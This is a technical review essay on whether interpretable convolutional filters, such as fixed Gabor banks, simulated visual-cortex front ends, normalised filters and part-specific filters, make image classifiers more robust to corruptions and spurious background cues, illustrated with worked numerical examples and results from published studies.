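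A gain in robustness might come from changing the filters at all, rather than from making them interpretable. Restricting filters in almost any way alters how closely a network fits its training pictures, and that alone can affect robustness. Experimenters therefore need to compare the interpretable filters with a change of equal size that does not raise interpretability. For a fixed edge filter with three rows of −1, 0, 1, they could shuffle the nine weights, which keeps their values but destroys the edge. For a method that trains each filter to respond to one class, they could apply the same penalty with a random set of pictures in place of the class, and adjust it until clean accuracy changes by the same amount. If the shuffled network also gains three points in fog, interpretability did not cause the gain.

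The interpretability score also needs checking under shift. If every wolf in the labelled pictures stands in snow, a unit that responds to snow will be mistaken for a wolf detector, and only pictures of wolves on grass can reveal the mistake. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in translation, where nobody could tell whether a unit responds to "doctor" or to "male" if every doctor in the data were a man. They ask that interpretations be falsifiable and predict failures in advance. For a wolf detector, that would mean stating before the test which backgrounds it should keep working on.

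## Why might interpretable filters help, and where can the reasoning fail?

People can recognise a cow in a field, on a beach or in a pencil sketch, apparently because its head, legs and outline look much the same in each. A filter that responds to one of those parts should keep working when the setting changes, while a filter that responds to an unnameable mixture of cow, pasture and glare might not. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues expressed a general version of this idea in 2013, concluding that the most robust approach to learning features is to "disentangle as many factors as possible" (quoted in Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022, *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*). A layer is disentangled if each of its units tracks one natural property of the scene, such as an object's position, colour or shape.

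The reasoning holds only if the filters a classifier relies on still detect their concepts in the new setting and those concepts still predict the class there.

### Detection and prediction

A filter can be easy to interpret and still fail to detect its feature. In the fog example above, the response of a vertical-edge filter fell from 21 to 6. If the next layer registers an edge only when the response is at least 10, it will miss this edge, even though the filter is still recognizable as an edge detector.

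Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give a case where a classifier fails even though its filter loses no information. Suppose a cow-shape unit outputs 2 or 3 for cows in training and −2 or −3 for other animals, and training sets the dividing line at 0. In the new setting the animals are partly hidden, and the unit outputs −0.4 for cows and −0.6 for other animals. A line at −0.5 would separate them perfectly, but because the line is at 0, the classifier labels every cow as another animal.

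Interpretability scores give some evidence of how well a filter detects its concept, though only under the conditions in the labelled pictures. They give no evidence about whether that concept will still predict the class elsewhere. For example, whether grass predicts cows in another country depends on where cows stand there and how people photograph them, not on the grass filter.

### Cow shape and grass

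*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) describes a network that learns to tell cows from camels using pictures in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The network then misclassifies easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches. A numerical example shows that the same failure can happen even when every filter is interpretable.

Suppose a classifier has just two filters. The shape filter gives s = +1 if it finds the shape of a cow and −1 if it finds the shape of a camel. The grass filter gives g = +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Cows and camels are equally common. Shape points to the right animal 90% of the time everywhere. Grass points to the right animal 95% of the time in training, but only 5% of the time in the new setting, where most of the cows are on beaches and most of the camels in meadows. Suppose also that the cues are independent given the class,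 meaning that among pictures of cows, the shape filter errs as often on grass as on sand. (Tall grass that hides a cow's legs would break this assumption.)

Under independence, each cue multiplies the odds. A cow shape makes a cow 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 times as likely relative to a camel, and grass makes it 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 times as likely. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

log-odds of cow = s × ln 9 + g × ln 19 = 2.20s + 2.94g

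The most accurate classifier for the training pictures answers "cow" when this total is positive. When the cues agree, its answer matches both. When a cow shape appears on sand, the total is 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, so the classifier answers "camel". Its answer therefore always matches the grass cue, which makes it 95% accurate in training and 5% accurate in the new setting. A classifier that used only shape would be 90% accurate in both.

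Detection never failed here, since the grass filter found grass correctly throughout. Prediction failed, and the filter's clear name did nothing to prevent it.

Arjovsky and colleagues ran a similar test with real training. They split handwritten digits into two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, then flipped a quarter of the labels, so that shape predicted the label only 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green to match its label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in another and 10% in the test set. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set. A network given the digits in grey scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% on the test. Colour alone would have scored 10% on the test set, so the network given coloured digits was also using shape a little.

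The result depends on which cue is stronger in training. If grass were right only 85% of the time in training, its weight would be ln(0.85 ÷ 0.15) = 1.73, the classifier would follow shape in every conflict, and its accuracy would be 90% in both settings. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) analyses a case of this kind, in which the stable cue is right 90% of the time and the unstable one 75% to 80%. When the unstable cue reversed, the classifier's decisions did not change, but its confidence became less accurate and its average squared-error loss rose from about 0.15 to 0.28.

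Additional stable cues would also help. If the original example also had a head filter that was right 90% of the time and independent of the other filters given the class, the classifier with the highest training accuracy would take a majority vote of the three filters. Its accuracy in the new setting would be 82% instead of 5%. That figure is optimistic because filters for the parts of one animal will rarely be so independent, since whatever hides the head may also hide the outline.

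### When shape is always right

Even a perfect cue may not stop a classifier from relying on the background. In the cow example, grass adds information only because the shape filter is sometimes wrong, whereas a cow's actual shape does determine that it is a cow. Nagarajan and colleagues tested a linear classifier on features that could separate two classes of digit perfectly, plus one input that represented only background colour, as cleanly as any unit could. The stronger the link between background and class in training, the worse the classifier did once the link reversed.

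Two causes have been identified for image classifiers' reliance on the background. One is that these classifiers end up with the smallest weights that separate the training pictures by a given margin. Some pictures are hard to classify by shape, so fitting all of them by shape alone takes large weights. The weights can be smaller if the classifier uses the background for typical pictures and shape for the few exceptions.

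The other cause is how training proceeds. At the start, each step moves a weight in proportion to how well its input agrees with the labels on average. If shape is always right and grass is right 95% of the time, the first step moves the shape weight by 1 and the grass weight by 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. Later steps shrink the grass weight relative to the shape weight, but extremely slowly. After the first step, a cow on sand would score 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, which is barely right. If something hid half the cow and halved the shape response, the score would be 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, which is wrong. To isolate this cause in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues copied the typical training pictures until they outnumbered the exceptions ten to one. The networks became less robust, even though the copies added no new information.

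### The same decisions from mixed units

In the cow example, interpretable filters were not sufficient for robustness. They aren't necessary either. Replace the two units by their sum, s + g, and their difference, s − g:

| Filters find | s | g | s + g | s − g | Log-odds of cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cow shape, grass | +1 | +1 | 2 | 0 | 5.14 |
| cow shape, sand | +1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −0.74 |
| camel shape, grass | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 | 0.74 |
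| camel shape, sand | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −5.14 |

Neither new unit tracks shape or grass. The sum gives 0 both for a cow shape on sand and for a camel shape on grass, which have nothing in common. But a linear classifier can recover the old units, since s is half of (s + g) + (s − g) and g is half of (s + g) − (s − g). The log-odds become

2.57 × (s + g) − 0.37 × (s − g)

which equals 2.20s + 2.94g for every picture. The decisions are the same, and so is the fall from 95% to 5%. A classifier that gives both mixed units a weight of 0.5 computes s exactly and gets 90% in both settings, using only units that nobody could name.

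Training can sometimes find such a combination. Arjovsky and colleagues propose a method that uses training data from several settings and penalises features whose link with the class differs between them. In simulations it recovered the right weights more accurately than ordinary training did, even when a rotation scrambled the inputs. It reached 66.9% accuracy on the reversed coloured digits. But it isn't reliable, and Kamath and colleagues found a simple case in which a practical form of it did worse than ordinary training. Still, it found evidence of which cue was stable by comparing settings, without needing nameable units.

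### Rotating a real network

Bau and colleagues made the same point with a real network in *Network Dissection*. They considered two explanations for why single units match concepts. Nameable concepts might lie in most directions through a layer, so that any mixture of units would match some concept, or training might favour the units themselves.

In one experiment, researchers replaced the 256 units in the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes with 256 mixtures of those units, produced by a random rotation. The mixtures included detectors for 80% fewer different concepts than the original units, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. This counts against the idea that any mixture of units would be as interpretable as the units themselves. Zhou and colleagues later repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet,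 and interpretability dropped in both.

The rotation need not change what the network does. If f(x) is the layer's responses to a picture x, and h is the rest of the network, the output is h(f(x)). If a modified h receives the rotated responses Qf(x) and first applies the reverse rotation, Qᵀ, the output is h(QᵀQf(x)) = h(f(x)). The outputs match for every picture, including foggy ones, sketches and adversarial ones, so the two networks have exactly the same robustness even though the rotated one has 80% fewer detected concepts.

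That argument relies on reversing the rotation by hand. To test whether a network could learn to use the rotated units without that step, Zhou and colleagues froze the network up to the fifth layer, reset the three layers after it and retrained them. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original units and to 51.7% with the rotated ones. This shows that a network can learn from rotated units, but the accuracies are for ordinary pictures, so they don't show whether the retrained networks are equally robust.

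Zhou and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from many networks, using data sets the networks had not trained on, and found that networks with more object detectors tended to give better accuracy. The classifiers were support vector machines, which Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, lists among the methods that rotating the inputs does not affect. Applying the same rotation to each network's features would therefore have removed most of the detectors without changing these accuracies. Better features and more detectors probably have a common cause, such as a richer training task.

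Rotation hides the concepts but keeps them as directions across several units, so such a layer could reasonably still count as interpretable. But interpretability in this sense does not guarantee robustness. In the cow example, shape and grass both had a clean direction, and the classifier still relied on grass.

### Where the choice of units does matter

The algebra works because the step after the rotation is linear. Most layers also replace negative totals with zero, and mixing before that step destroys information. In the table, a camel shape on grass gives (0, −2) and a camel shape on sand gives (−2, 0). Both become (0, 0), so no later layer can tell them apart.

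Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, tested this in a small convolutional network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They rotated a layer's totals before the zeroing step, froze the result and retrained everything after it, then repeated this for the next layer. Even after retraining, the error rose about as much as if they had left the frozen layers at random weights.

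The zeroing step may also be why units match concepts. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), rotation reduced the interpretability of units in a normal ResNet-50 but not in a modified version without this step. Even before rotation, the modified network had far fewer units that matched a concept. The match is probably only partial, though. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that single units in language models match target features better than random rotations do, but much less well than the best rotation does.

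Single units therefore matter to how a network computes. This doesn't show that interpretable filters make the network more robust, because the network can rely on a unit that detects grass as much as on one that detects shape.

### What interpretability could still change

Interpretable units could affect what a network learns from limited data. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that a linear classifier trained only to fit the labels as well as possible makes the same predictions from disentangled units as from linear mixtures of them. This equivalence no longer holds if training also favours using few units. Suppose a classifier needs only one of two units, with weights (1, 0). After the units are rotated by 45 degrees, it needs weights (0.71, 0.71). The sum of the squared weights is 1 in both cases, but the sum of the absolute weights rises from 1 to 1.41. A penalty on absolute weights (L1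 regularisation) is therefore smaller for the unrotated units, while a penalty on squared weights (L2) is the same for both.

Ng proves that with L1 regularisation, the number of training examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. For any method whose predictions don't change when the features are rotated, it grows at least in proportion to that number in the worst case. In simulations with 100 examples, up to 1,000 features and only one relevant feature, L1 kept the error very low, while the error with L2 approached the 50% expected from guessing. Lachapelle and colleagues found a similar advantage for disentangled features in simulations where 5% of the features mattered and examples were few, but it disappeared as the number of examples grew.

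These results concern irrelevant features, which don't predict the class anywhere, whereas grass does predict it in training. If a penalty limited the cow classifier to one unit, the classifier would pick grass, because 95% is higher than 90%. Learning from fewer examples would also raise clean accuracy, so by itself it would not count as effective robustness.

Some kinds of mixing can do harm even with plenty of data. Nagarajan and colleagues consider one unit that carries shape (+1 for a cow, −1 for a camel) and another that carries shape plus background, where the background is +0.5 or −0.5. The second unit has the right sign on every training picture. The smallest weights that give every picture a margin of at least 1 are 0.8 and 0.4, so the score is 1.2 × shape + 0.4 × background. If the background falls to −4 in a new setting, a cow scores −0.4 and the classifier labels it a camel.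 With shape and background in separate units, the smallest weights are 1 and 0, and the background has no effect. In a related test with a real network, they drew a line in one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 picture, regardless of class. Making the line brighter at test time cut accuracy by at least 27%. The two-unit example is the best theoretical case for separate units, but it doesn't cover every mixture. Mixing the separate units by rotation would not harm these small-weight classifiers.

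Interpretable filters might also make a classifier less sensitive to noise. Suppose a unit outputs zero for any total below 3, and noise shifts its total by at most 2. On an empty sky, where the total would otherwise be 0, the noise has no effect on later layers through that unit. Such a threshold suits a filter that responds strongly to wheels and hardly at all to anything else, but it would erase the weak responses of a filter that carries faint traces of several concepts. Superposition, in which features share units, could make this problem worse. However, the benefit would come from strong, rare responses, and a filter could respond that way to a pattern that people can't name.

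Finally, a person who knows that grass is unreliable can set the grass filter's weight to zero. The classifier then uses only the shape filter and is 90% accurate in both settings. Switching off s + g or s − g would not have the same effect, because each carries half of the shape signal. The correction depends on knowledge from outside the network, because grass is the better cue in the training pictures.

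## Do fixed, easily described filters in the first layer help?

The simplest way to give a network describable filters is to design them by hand and keep them fixed during training. Researchers have mostly done this in the first layer, where useful patterns are simple enough to write as formulas. They usually choose Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges much as some cells in the mammalian visual cortex do. Networks with such filters often gain a few points of accuracy on corrupted images but lose some on clean ones. However, sets of filters that are equally easy to describe differ in how much they help, and some do harm.

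### What a Gabor filter does

A Gabor filter is a wave that fades with distance from its centre. Morita and Okuno (2026), in *Effects of Gabor Filters on Classification Performance of CNNs*, write its weight at position (x, y) as

G(x, y) = A × exp(−(x² + y²) ÷ 2σ²) × cos((2π ÷ λ)(x cos θ + y sin θ) − φ)

The exponential makes the filter fade away from its centre, and a larger σ makes it fade more slowly. The cosine produces the stripes. Its wavelength λ is the distance in pixels from one positive stripe to the next, and θ is the direction in which the stripes alternate, so θ = 0 gives vertical stripes. The phase φ shifts the stripes sideways, and A scales all the weights.

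With A = 1, λ = 5.66, σ = 2.2, θ = 0 and φ = 0, the five central weights of the middle row are −0.40, 0.40, 1, 0.40 and −0.40. This filter responds best to a bright vertical line about three pixels wide. Changing φ to π/2, a quarter of a cycle, changes the weights to −0.53, −0.81, 0, 0.81 and 0.53, which makes the filter a smoother version of the edge filter with rows of −1, 0, 1.

### A simulated visual cortex

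The best-known network of this kind is VOneNet, which Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*. They first compared the features of 30 networks with recordings from single cells in the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques. The networks that predicted the recordings better were also more accurate under weak adversarial attacks (r = 0.85). The team then replaced the first block of several networks with a fixed, three-stage simulation of V1.

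First, a bank of Gabor filters processes the picture, with each filter applied to one colour channel. The filters' orientations, wavelengths, sizes and shapes are drawn at random from distributions measured in primates.

The second stage turns the filters' totals into the responses of 256 simple cells and 256 complex cells. A simple cell replaces negative totals with zero. A complex cell's response depends on the sum of the squares of the totals from two Gabor filters whose phases differ by a quarter of a cycle. If a stripe gives totals of 3 and 4, and moving it slightly changes them to 5 and 0, the squares add up to 25 in both cases, so the complex cell detects the stripe regardless of its exact position.

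The third stage adds random noise to every response, both in training and in use. The variance of the noise equals the response, because the firing of real cells varies in roughly this way. The simulation scales the average response to 0.324 spikes. At that level the noise has a standard deviation of √0.324, or 0.57, so it is larger than the signal in a single unit. The noisy responses feed into the rest of an ordinary network, which is trained on ImageNet in the usual way.

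The table gives accuracies in per cent for networks based on ResNet-50. The attack column gives the average accuracy under six weak PGD attacks, one of which can shift each pixel value by at most one brightness level out of 255. The scores for altered VOneNets are the full version's scores plus the changes that Dapello and colleagues measured.

| Network | Clean | ImageNet-C | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
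| ResNet-50 | 75.6 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| VOneNet | 71.7 | 40.0 | 51.1 |
| VOneNet without noise | 74.3 | 41.5 | 20.5 |
| VOneNet without fine-stripe filters | 67.0 | 41.9 | 47.3 |
| VOneNet with uniformly drawn filters | 71.2 | 38.9 | 51.5 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 62.4 | 32.3 | 52.3 |
| ResNet-50, trained with adversarial noise and altered textures | 74.1 | 52.6 | 17.3 |

VOneNet's accuracy rose by 34.7 points under adversarial attack but only 1.2 points on corrupted images, and fell by 3.9 points on clean images. The paper's headline improvement of 18% is the average of the first two figures, so nearly all of it comes from the gain under attack. Training with adversarial noise and altered textures raised accuracy on corrupted images by 13.8 points and reduced accuracy on clean images by less than VOneNet did.

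### How much comes from the noise?

When the noise was removed, VOneNet lost 30.6 of the 34.7 points of accuracy it had gained under attack, but its accuracy on corrupted images rose by 1.5 points. The noise-free version scored 2.7 points higher than ResNet-50 on corrupted images and 1.3 points lower on clean ones. That 2.7-point gain is the fairest estimate of how much the Gabor filters and the two cell types contribute to corruption robustness.

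For attacks, it is harder to separate the contributions of the simulated cells and the noise, because the noise works much better with the cells than without them. Dapello and colleagues also added the same noise to an ordinary ResNet-50, after its first block, and this gave less than half of VOneNet's total improvement, averaged over attacks and corruptions.

Noise can also make a network seem more robust than it is, because it makes the most harmful change harder for an attacker to find. To guard against this, the team averaged ten samples of the gradient at every step of the attack. They also switched the noise off during the attack, and a network trained with noise still kept more than half of its advantage. Most of the benefit therefore came from what the later layers had learned during training with noise.

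The noise also undermines the correlation that inspired the design, because VOneNets with and without noise predict the V1 recordings about equally well but differ by 30 points in accuracy under attack.

Removing the Gabor filters for fine stripes tests more directly whether being easy to describe makes a filter robust. Accuracy on corrupted images rose by 1.9 points, mainly under noise and blur, while clean accuracy fell by 4.7. The remaining filters are no easier to describe, since a fine stripe is as easy to describe as a broad one. But filters for fine stripes are less reliable on noisy or blurred images, because pixel noise resembles fine stripes more than broad ones and blur erases fine stripes first.

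### Do the filters have to match biology?

In *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness*, Barbulescu, Marques and Oliveira (2023) later compared two sets of easily described filters. They built two VOneNets without noise. One had Gabor filters whose properties followed the distributions measured in primates. For the other, they drew each property independently from a uniform distribution over the same range. They trained four copies of each network, and four of an ordinary ResNet-18, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small pictures.

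| First stage | Clean accuracy (%) | Average over 15 corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learned filters | 57.7 | 22.1 |
| Uniform Gabor filters | 55.7 | 21.8 |
| Biological Gabor filters | 56.6 | 23.9 |

The biological bank did better than the uniform one on all 15 corruptions. The uniform bank did slightly worse than the ordinary network, even though each of its filters has an exact formula. Similarly, in the 2020 experiments, VOneNet with uniformly drawn filters scored 38.9% on ImageNet-C, almost the same as ResNet-50. These results suggest that using easily described filters is not enough to make a network more robust.

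Barbulescu and colleagues traced the difference to filters that are tuned to fine patterns and are also very small for their wavelength. The uniform bank has many of these filters, but they are rare in primates and therefore in the biological bank. They respond more strongly than the other filters and have a large influence on later layers. For the filters that both banks contain, the later layers learned similar weights.

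These results concern which Gabor filters to use, but they provide little evidence about whether biology is the best guide to choosing them. The experiment did not include a filter bank that left out the troublesome filters for purely practical reasons, and such a bank might do just as well.

### Adding a retina

Before signals reach V1, they pass through the retina and a relay station in the brain. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2024) simulated these stages too in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. Their RetinaNet subtracts the average brightness of the surroundings from each pixel and divides by that average, which cancels changes in the strength of the light. It then applies filters that subtract a wide blur from a narrow one, so they respond to spots that differ from their surroundings. One of its four channels also divides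 the result by the local contrast. A second network, EVNet, applies VOneNet's Gabor filters after these steps. Neither network adds noise.

On Tiny ImageNet's corruptions, RetinaNet improved on the ordinary network by 12.3% in relative terms, and EVNet by 18.5%. For ResNet-18, average accuracy on corruptions rose from 22.0% to 24.7% with the retina stage and 26.0% with both stages, while clean accuracy fell from 58.0% to 57.6% and 55.7%. For VGG-16, an older network, the Gabor stage alone raised accuracy on corruptions only from 16.8% to 17.3%. The retina stage alone raised it to 19.1%, and the two together to 20.4%.

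The same researchers then moved to full-sized ImageNet pictures, restored the noise and revised the retinal stage. Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025), in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*, report these accuracies in per cent, averaged over three copies of each network:

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | VOneNet | EVNet |
|---|---|---|---|
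| Clean | 75.4 | 72.9 | 70.4 |
| Noise | 29.2 | 35.9 | 39.6 |
| Blur | 34.6 | 34.8 | 37.5 |
| Weather | 36.1 | 32.6 | 30.6 |
| Digital effects | 49.5 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Cartoons | 51.2 | 55.5 | 57.1 |
| Drawings | 20.9 | 30.5 | 33.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 23.3 | 23.1 | 22.7 |

EVNet gained 10.4 points under noise and lost 5.5 in simulated weather. An average over all corruptions hides this difference, which would matter to someone choosing a classifier for a car. The retinal stage's correction for brightness may be part of the reason for the loss in weather. In the row of pixels used earlier, fog changes 1, 1, 1, 8, 8 to 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, so the step at the edge shrinks from 7 to 2, a factor of 3.5. If the network first divides by the average brightness, which fog raises from 3.8 to 4.8, the step shrinks from 1.84 to 0.42, a factor of 4.4. The correction can't be the whole explanation, because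 VOneNet lacks it and also lost accuracy in bad weather.

Removing EVNet's Gabor stage raised its accuracy on corruptions from 41.9% to 42.7% and its clean accuracy from 70.5% to 71.6%. Only accuracy under attack fell, by 2 points. The Gabor filters therefore don't make this network more robust to corruptions when it already has retinal spot filters. Those spot filters are also easy to describe, so the result is stronger evidence against Gabor filters than against easily described filters in general.

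Piper and colleagues also trained networks with PRIME, which randomly alters the training images. PRIME alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy on corrupted images from about 39% to 52.6%, and its accuracy on clean images slightly, to 76.0%. Adding EVNet's front end raised accuracy on corrupted images to 53.2% but cut accuracy on clean images to 72.0%. The front end helped more under adversarial attack, raising accuracy from 14.3% to 30.7%.

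### Drawings and planted cues

The largest gain in the table above is 13 points on drawings, which people recognize easily. When Piper and colleagues showed the networks pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, ResNet-50 based 18.8% of its decisions on shape, VOneNet 31.6% and EVNet 48.9%. Relying more on shape should help a network with drawings, which have little texture. It should also help on ImageNet-Sketch, but EVNet did slightly worse there than ResNet-50. Reliance on shape, as this test measures it, therefore does not reliably predict accuracy on a particular set of line art.

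Two smaller studies found that fixed filters can make a network rely less on misleading cues. Malhotra, Evans and Bowers (2019), in *Adding biological constraints to CNNs makes image classification more human-like and robust*, added fine-grained cues to training pictures, and ordinary networks learned to use them when the cues predicted the class. A fixed Gabor layer reduced this reliance but also lowered accuracy somewhat. A filter tuned to broader stripes responds only weakly to a pattern a pixel or two wide, so little of such a cue reaches the later layers.

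The same group followed this with a broader study, *Biological convolutions improve DNN robustness to noise and generalisation* (Evans, Malhotra and Bowers, 2021), published in *Neural Networks* in 2022. They compared networks that had fixed banks of biological filters, particularly Gabor filters, with standard networks that learned all their filters. The fixed filters improved accuracy by around 20% to 35% on new test sets from outside the training domain, and also made the networks more tolerant of noise. These accuracy gains are much larger than EVNet's average gain of 4.7 points over five sets of drawings, cartoons and other renditions. However, the group made the test pictures itself, and the gap between the two results makes it risky to assume that either would carry over to another data set.

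### Training at one distance and testing at another

Morita and Okuno tested how networks handle changes in viewing distance, which a robot would often meet. They photographed ten objects on a turntable in a darkroom, from four distances between 39.5 and 62 cm and from five heights. Each object turned through a full circle, giving 8,400 greyscale pictures. They trained networks on pictures from one distance and tested them on the other three, with five runs for each of the four training distances.

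They compared plain pictures with three banks of Gabor filters, each covering four orientations. The first bank used one wavelength (5.66 pixels) and one phase, and the second added another phase. The third also had two phases, but gave one of them a longer wavelength of 8 pixels. The network received the positive and negative responses as separate maps. These are the average test accuracies in per cent:

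| Input | AlexNet | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pictures | 61.9 | 87.4 | 92.1 |
| One wavelength, one phase | 66.0 | 86.4 | 88.2 |
| One wavelength, two phases | 66.3 | 87.6 | 91.1 |
| Two wavelengths, two phases | 68.6 | 88.9 | 94.4 |

AlexNet improved with every filter bank. For the two deeper networks, Morita and Okuno found no significant difference between plain and filtered pictures, although the bank with two wavelengths had the highest average. Most of ResNet-18's 2.3-point gain came from one training distance, 47 cm, where the two-wavelength bank raised accuracy from 83.5% to 91.4%. With training at 39.5 cm, the same bank lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 89.5%.

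The second and third banks have the same number of filters and are about equally easy to describe. Yet with ResNet-18, one did worse than plain pictures and the other did better. A likely reason is that patterns look smaller from farther away. An object at 62 cm looks about 0.64 times as wide as at 39.5 cm, so a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels in the near picture repeats about every 5 pixels in the far one. A bank with filters for both wavelengths can respond to the pattern at either distance.

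Morita and Okuno also trained linear classifiers on the outputs of each block of ResNet-18. With Gabor filters, accuracy peaked at an earlier block, which fits the larger gain for AlexNet, a network with few layers. With fixed filters, a small network may not need to learn as much about edges from few pictures. The benefit is modest in absolute terms, since AlexNet with the best filter bank was still 23 points behind ResNet-18 without one.

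The study did not report accuracy at the training distance, so the gains may partly reflect better classification overall rather than better transfer. The darkroom setting also excluded changing backgrounds and weather.

### Balancing the weights

A filter can cope with changes in brightness without a fixed pattern. Perez and Yu (2025), in *Normalize Filters! Classical Wisdom for Deep Vision*, start from the rule that a change in lighting or haze roughly multiplies every pixel value by a gain g and adds an offset o. A filter's response f(x) then becomes

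f(g × x + o) = g × f(x) + o × (sum of the filter's weights)

The last term is zero if the weights add up to zero. For example, one row of the edge filter, −1, 0, 1, gives 7 on pixels 1, 1, 8. If haze adds 3 to every pixel, the values become 4, 4, 11 and the row still gives 7. Training could easily produce a row of −1, 0, 2 instead, which gives 15 before the haze and 18 after it. On a uniform patch of 1, 1, 1, which has no edge, the haze raises this second row's response from 1 to 4.

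Perez and Yu let the network learn its filters as usual, but scale each filter's positive weights to add up to 1 and its negative weights to add up to −1. A filter with only positive weights becomes an average. The offset cancels out in any filter with both kinds of weight. The gain remains, so a dimmer picture weakens every response by the same factor.

A ResNet-34 with this change had almost the same accuracy on clean ImageNet images as the ordinary network, 73.2% against 73.3%. When each image received a random gain and offset of up to 30%, it scored 72.8% and the ordinary network 68.6%. When a large constant was added as well, it scored 67.0% and the ordinary network 2.1%. These tests use the very distortions that the method cancels in theory, so they show the most it could help.

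The gains were smaller on unaltered pictures. On photographs taken in low light, accuracy rose from 28.3% to 34.2%. For star clusters, a network trained on one galaxy and tested on a brighter one improved from 50.2% to 51.9%. Training an ordinary network on pictures with random changes in brightness also removed most of the advantage. On CIFAR-10, that network matched the normalised one under mild changes and fell behind only under the large constant shift, scoring 76.9% against 90.8%.

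Perez and Yu describe normalised filters as more interpretable, meaning that they respond predictably to brightness, which is different from matching a pattern a person can name. If we shuffle the nine weights of the edge filter, they still add up to zero, so the filter ignores a uniform offset just as well, but it no longer detects an edge. The protection against haze comes from the balance of the weights, which a filter can have even if nobody can describe the pattern it matches.

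Unbalanced weights may also have made the uniform Gabor bank less robust. A Gabor filter much smaller than its wavelength covers only part of one stripe, so with φ = 0 its weights are nearly all positive and it mostly measures brightness. Barbulescu and colleagues found the strongest responses among filters that were small for their wavelength, but they did not test whether unbalanced weights caused the uniform bank's lower robustness.

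### Edges and objects

Ordinary networks already have many describable filters in their first layer, such as AlexNet's colour detectors. Replacing that layer with Gabor filters makes it somewhat easier to describe, but also changes the range of wavelengths, the treatment of colour and the number of filters, and stops the layer from adapting to the training pictures. Any of these changes could affect robustness.

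Newer designs change even more at once. *ODF-Net* (Patel, Kaphle and colleagues, November 2026) introduces a network that passes images through a fixed bank of orientation filters and then a learned "diffusion encoder", runs a shortened ResNet alongside them, and joins the two branches near the end. Trained only on clean pictures, the network was more robust to corruptions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than full-length ResNets, with 63% fewer parameters than ResNet-18 and 57% fewer than ResNet-50. This makes it a promising design for small devices. But comparing complete networks can't separate the effect of the fixed filters from that of the encoder or the shorter ResNet.

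Edge filters respond to blades of grass as well as to the outline of a cow. A fixed first layer can weaken a cue that depends on very fine detail, as in the experiment with planted cues, but it passes on most of the information that distinguishes a meadow from a beach. Later layers can therefore still rely on grass to recognise cows.

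## Do filters trained to respond to one part or one class help?

Even when the first layer is fixed, filters in later layers can still respond to a mix of a cow's head and the grass around it. Several research groups have therefore trained each later filter to respond to a single object part or a single class. These filters are easier to interpret, but there is little evidence that they cope better with unseen conditions. In the most direct test, networks did better on corrupted images when their units were less specific to single classes. Classifiers that first map out an object's parts have shown larger gains, but they also learn from much more detailed labels.

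### One filter for one part

Zhang, Wu and Zhu introduced the best-known method in 2018 in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*. They wanted each filter in a network's top layers to respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head, without needing labels for the parts.

The method compares a filter's feature map with a set of templates. A map of n × n positions has n² templates, one for each place where the part might be, and one more for pictures that lack the part. Each template is a grid of the same size as the map. Apart from a constant scale, its value at each position is

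1 − 4d ÷ n, but never less than −1

where d is the number of steps, across plus down, from the template's centre. On an 8 × 8 map the value is 1 at the centre, 0.5 one step away, 0 two steps away and −1 from four steps onwards. The template for a missing part is −1 everywhere.

Suppose a filter responds with 10 to a cat's head and with 6 to a paw five steps away. The method finds the strongest response, takes the template centred there and multiplies each response by the template's value at that position. The response to the head stays at 10, but the response to the paw becomes −6, which the method replaces with zero, so later layers receive only the response to the head. The method also applies this masking when the trained network classifies new pictures.

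Masking hides the paw from later layers but does not stop the filter from responding to it. For that, the method adds a term to the training loss. It measures the fit between a feature map x and a template T by multiplying them position by position and adding up the products. In the example, the fit with the head template is 10 − 6 = 4, and it would be 10 if the filter ignored the paw. The method turns the fit into a probability, p(x | T) = exp(fit) ÷ Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 over the training pictures. The added term is then

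filter loss = −Σ p(T) Σ p(x | T) ln [p(x | T) ÷ p(x)]

with the first sum over templates and the second over feature maps. Without its minus sign, this is the mutual information between maps and templates, or how much the map reveals about where the part is and whether it is there at all. The settings in the paper make all n² + 1 templates equally likely in advance. A tiny 2 × 2 map would have five templates. If the map always identified the right one, the mutual information would be ln 5, or 1.61, and if the map looked the same for every picture it would be 0.

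Zhang and colleagues show that a filter with a lower filter loss stays inactive on pictures of other classes and responds in one place on pictures of its own class. The method assigns each filter to the class that activates it most. The part the filter responds to emerges during training, and it was often the animal's head.

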